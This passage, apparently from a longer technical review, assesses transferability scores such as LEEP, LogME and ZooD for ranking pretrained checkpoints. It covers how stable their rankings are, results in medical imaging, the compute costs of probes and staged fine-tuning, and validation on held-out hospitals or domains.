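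Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP can't exceed the average log-likelihood of the best new output layer on the same examples, as long as LEEP's own predictor is one of the layers considered. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a good result. In one of their main tests, they built 200 tasks from CIFAR-100 for each of two fixed networks, with between 2 and 100 classes per task. LEEP correlated well with accuracy after transfer, but LEEP and accuracy both tend to fall as the number of classes rises, which would produce some correlation by itself. Because the test compares tasks for a fixed network, it also doesn't show how well LEEP ranks networks for a single task, which is the comparison needed to choose a checkpoint.

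LEEP doesn't work for a checkpoint without an output layer, such as a self-supervised one. LogME uses the feature vectors instead. With the feature vectors in a matrix Φ, the labels written as numbers in y, and the weights of a new linear layer in w, it computes

p(y | Φ) = ∫ p(y | Φ, w) p(w) dw

and takes the logarithm. The integral averages over all possible output layers, with very large weights counting for less, so a checkpoint scores well when many layers fit the labels. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, note that this makes the score less prone to overfitting than one based on the single best layer.

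### How stable the rankings are

Researchers usually judge these scores by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that a score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. A weighted version gives the top models more influence.

A high weighted τ can be misleading. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined a widely used test with 11 ImageNet models, mostly ResNets and DenseNets of different sizes. They made a fixed ranking that put the larger models of these families first, regardless of the new task. It had an average weighted τ of 0.91 over six datasets, while LogME, the best of the six scores they tried, had 0.57. They designed the ranking to exploit a known pattern in the benchmark, so 0.91 probably overstates how well ranking by size would work elsewhere. But when they removed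 the larger versions, leaving seven models, one per family, no score was reliable across the datasets.

The size of a gap between LogME scores is also a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On pet breeds, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to half a point of accuracy or to 2.5 points.

Ranking checkpoints by size doesn't help when they share an architecture, which is where a good score would be most useful. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, using 13 ResNet-18 checkpoints, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other 12 each on a different collection of medical images. They also used eight of these collections as new tasks, each time leaving out the checkpoint pretrained on that collection. They computed seven scores, including LEEP and LogME, on random samples with the same mix of classes.

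On five samples of about 27 breast ultrasound scans each, LogME ranked the checkpoint trained on blood cells first four times and last once. LEEP, the most stable score on small datasets, ranked this checkpoint last every time, but it ranked a checkpoint trained on abdominal CT scans first on one sample and fifth on another. Larger samples made the rankings more stable, but even with all the training data, they agreed poorly with the checkpoints' order after full fine-tuning.

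The ranking of the checkpoints after fine-tuning was unstable too, which limits how well any score could predict it. For the breast scans, the blood-cell checkpoint came third, sixth or tenth by AUC, depending on the training sample. A checkpoint trained on colon tissue tied for second by accuracy but came eleventh by AUC. The test set has only 156 scans, and the colon checkpoint classified 134 of them correctly, four fewer than the winner. Some gaps were much clearer, such as the one for skin lesions, where the ImageNet checkpoint reached an AUC of 0.981 and the next best reached 0.955.

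How well a score works also depends on the pretraining data. In Kazemi and colleagues' tests, LogME's average weighted τ was 0.53 for models pretrained on ImageNet, but between 0.21 and 0.40 for the same architectures pretrained on four smaller datasets. They propose a score that needs no labels. It measures how far a model's weights move when the model is fine-tuned for two epochs on its own predictions. Its averages, between 0.25 and 0.46, are not much better.

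The reliability of these scores also depends on the new task. In *Guided Recommendation for Model Fine-Tuning*, Li, Fowlkes and colleagues compared LogME and two similar scores on 22 pretrained models. All three did far worse on aircraft and pneumonia than on dog breeds, whose pictures come from ImageNet. The scores describe the features before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues argue that this starting point matters less as the training set grows. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) found that one score consistently beat another on the street scenes of Cityscapes but consistently lost to it on ADE20K, another collection of scenes.

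### ZooD, a score for unseen domains

None of these scores was designed for a model that has to work at a site that supplied no training data. Dong, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *ZooD*, developed one for this purpose. It requires labelled examples from several domains, such as hospitals, cameras or styles of picture:

1. Hold out one domain and pool the others.
2. Fit a linear layer to the pooled features, averaging over possible weights as LogME does, and compute how probable the held-out labels are.
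3. Fit a normal distribution to the pooled features and compute how probable the held-out features are.
4. Add the two logarithms, and average the result over every choice of held-out domain.

If Φ and y are the pooled features and labels, and Φ′ and y′ the held-out ones, the score for one split is

log p(y′ | Φ′, y, Φ) + log p(Φ′ | Φ)

The first term is high when a layer trained on the known domains also works on the new one. The second is high when the features have a similar distribution in the known and new domains, but it also depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature doesn't change what a new layer can learn, but it raises the log-probability of each picture by 0.69 per dimension. The features therefore need a common scale before the candidates can be compared.

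Dong and colleagues ranked 35 pretrained models on seven datasets. To find the true order, they trained a linear layer on all domains but one, tested it on the remaining domain, and repeated this for each domain. The table gives the weighted τ for ZooD, LogME and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by a vote among the 200 most similar pictures.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | LogME | ZooD |
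|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Office-Home (objects in four styles) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| NICO, animals | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NICO, vehicles | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

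ZooD and LogME perform almost equally well on five datasets. ZooD's advantage comes from the wildlife-camera images and DomainNet, where the nearest-neighbour classifier also beats LogME by a wide margin. Dong and colleagues scored that classifier on held-out domains too, so holding out a domain may matter more than the rest of ZooD's formula.

ZooD took about 13 GPU hours to rank all 35 models on all seven datasets, while the brute-force comparison took about 35,140, or roughly 1,000 per model. The brute-force comparison trained only linear layers on frozen features, with up to ten trial settings and three repeats, rather than fine-tuning the full models. Someone who saved the features once and trained the layers on them could probably make a similar comparison in far fewer GPU hours, but couldn't randomly alter the images during training.

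A linear layer on ZooD's top-ranked checkpoint reached 96.0% accuracy on PACS and 84.6% on Office-Home, compared with 88.1% and 70.6% for the best earlier method. Much of this gain probably comes from the stronger pretrained models in ZooD's pool, a difference Dong and colleagues did not control for. The candidates also differed in architecture and pretraining data, so the results don't show that ZooD can distinguish between similar checkpoints.

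### The best choice depends on the adaptation method

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the top-ranked models in full. This lowered accuracy on unseen domains from 96.0% to 90.6% on PACS but raised it from 37.3% to about 52.6% on the wildlife cameras. They suggest that training only the output layer works better when the pretrained features already suit the task.

The ranking of the checkpoints can also change with the adaptation method. Hwang and colleagues' LAION-2B checkpoint ranked first after linear probing but last after full fine-tuning. The best transferability score can depend on the method too. Of the four scores that Kazemi and colleagues compared on ImageNet models, ETran had the highest average τ for full fine-tuning and the lowest when they trained only the output layer.

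*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the combination of checkpoint and prediction head, the part that turns features into a prediction. Its four checkpoints share an architecture that reads signals from bedside monitors. One is a general model, and the other three were trained further to predict deterioration, circulatory decline or respiratory decline. Wang and colleagues froze each checkpoint and paired it with four heads. One head, the cosine prototype, averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new patient to the class whose average points in the most similar direction.

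Over six clinical tasks, the average AUC of the 16 checkpoint-head pairs ranged from 0.505, about the same as guessing, to 0.626. The deterioration checkpoint with the cosine prototype did best on average, but the best pair varied by task, and the ranking of the heads changed with the checkpoint. Choosing the best head on one checkpoint and reusing it on another is therefore risky. This result doesn't prove that the ranking of the checkpoints changes with the head, because one checkpoint could do best with every head even if the heads ranked differently on each checkpoint.

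The data are also limited, with only one to six patients who had the outcome in each training sample. With 20 such patients and 60 others in the test group, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.08, so some of the changes between tasks may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that picking the combination with the best score on the training patients was often unreliable and could be worse than keeping one fixed combination. Their own system, AutoAdapt, weights several combinations and uses a default when the evidence is weak. It reached an average AUC of 0.877 on these tasks, compared with 0.585 for the best competing method. Because they also used these data to develop the system, and the number of patients was so small, this large gain needs independent confirmation.

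The amount of labelled data may affect the choice too. On the same six tasks, a frozen checkpoint with a new head did about as well as full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.560). At another hospital, with 32 positive and 32 negative patients per task, full fine-tuning did much better (0.655 against 0.548).

### Probes, shortlists and staged fine-tuning

Scores are unreliable for similar checkpoints, so it is better to train the candidates when there is enough compute. The table gives the rough compute needed for ten candidates, measured in plain runs of one network over all the training pictures. The figures are based on 50 epochs of fine-tuning, with each epoch equal to about three plain runs, and leave out the small amount of compute needed to fit a linear layer to saved features.

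| Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for all ten | 10 | Wrong order if the whole network will be fine-tuned |
| Probes, then full fine-tuning of the best three | 460 | Losing a checkpoint that would have improved a lot |
| Staged elimination | 375 | Losing a checkpoint that learns slowly at first |
| Full fine-tuning of all ten | 1,500 | Too little budget left to tune the settings |

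A user who will keep the features frozen can stop after the linear probe, because training the probe is the adaptation. Someone who plans full fine-tuning should use the probe to narrow the candidates. Renggli and colleagues regard it as one of the strongest ways to search for a model, but the model it selects can still be much worse than the best one. They recommend reserving one place on the shortlist for the model with the highest reported accuracy and filling the rest by probe accuracy, which often works better than using either ranking alone. If the reported accuracies are tied, the reserved place could go to the checkpoint with the best published robustness results.

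Staged elimination applies sequential halving to training time. In the table, all ten checkpoints train for five epochs, the best five continue to ten epochs, the best two to 20, and the winner to 50. But an early lead can disappear by the end of training, as it did for some of PyTorch's pairs. A learning rate that falls during training makes this more likely, because accuracy often rises late, as the steps get smaller. Keeping every candidate within the margin of error at each stage is safer than dropping exactly half.

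Each finalist also needs its own learning rate, since a rate that suits one checkpoint can ruin another. Trying four learning rates takes about four times as much compute as trying one. All the finalists should get the same number of trials, because a checkpoint with more trials has more chances of a lucky score. Claßen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each checkpoint on each task, and report using 0.42 kilowatt-hours of electricity for the task with 546 training pictures and 65.68 kilowatt-hours for the one with 97,477.

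A network trained from scratch on the new data is a useful baseline when there are plenty of labels. On all three of Claßen and colleagues' abdominal CT tasks, a ResNet-18 that its developers had trained only on the task's own data beat every fine-tuned checkpoint. The margins were small, and the training set-ups differed.

### Holding out a hospital, a camera or a month

A model can also learn misleading cues during adaptation, such as the signs of a text's source in Tan and colleagues' experiments. If one hospital supplies most of the diseased patients, the checkpoint whose features most clearly identify that hospital's scanner has an advantage on a random validation sample from the same hospitals.

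The validation set should therefore include scans from at least one hospital that supplied no training scans. Robustness measured before adaptation is no substitute, because fine-tuning can eliminate a checkpoint's effective robustness. Fang and colleagues' camera-trap results have the same limitation as a random split, because their test and training pictures came from the same locations. The gain of 1.1 points may not apply to a camera in a new location.

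With data from several hospitals, one can hold out each hospital in turn, adapt every candidate on the rest, and average the held-out results. The learning rate and other settings have to be chosen using only the training hospitals, or the result no longer shows how a checkpoint does at a new hospital. The number of hospitals limits the precision of the average, however many scans each one supplies. For example, if checkpoint A beats B by 6, 4 and 5 points at three hospitals and loses by 3 at the fourth, its average lead is 3 points. The standard error is about 2 points, and with only four hospitals the 95% margin is about 6.5 points either way. A is still the better guess, but B could easily do better at a fifth hospital.

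Holding out domains doesn't guarantee a better choice, as Zaveri's tests showed. It works best when the held-out domain differs from the training data in the same way as the deployment data will. If the model will be used on images from new cameras, the validation images should come from cameras that are absent from the training data. If it will be used at one hospital for years, the most recent months of data make a better validation set than a random sample, and all the training data should come from before those months.
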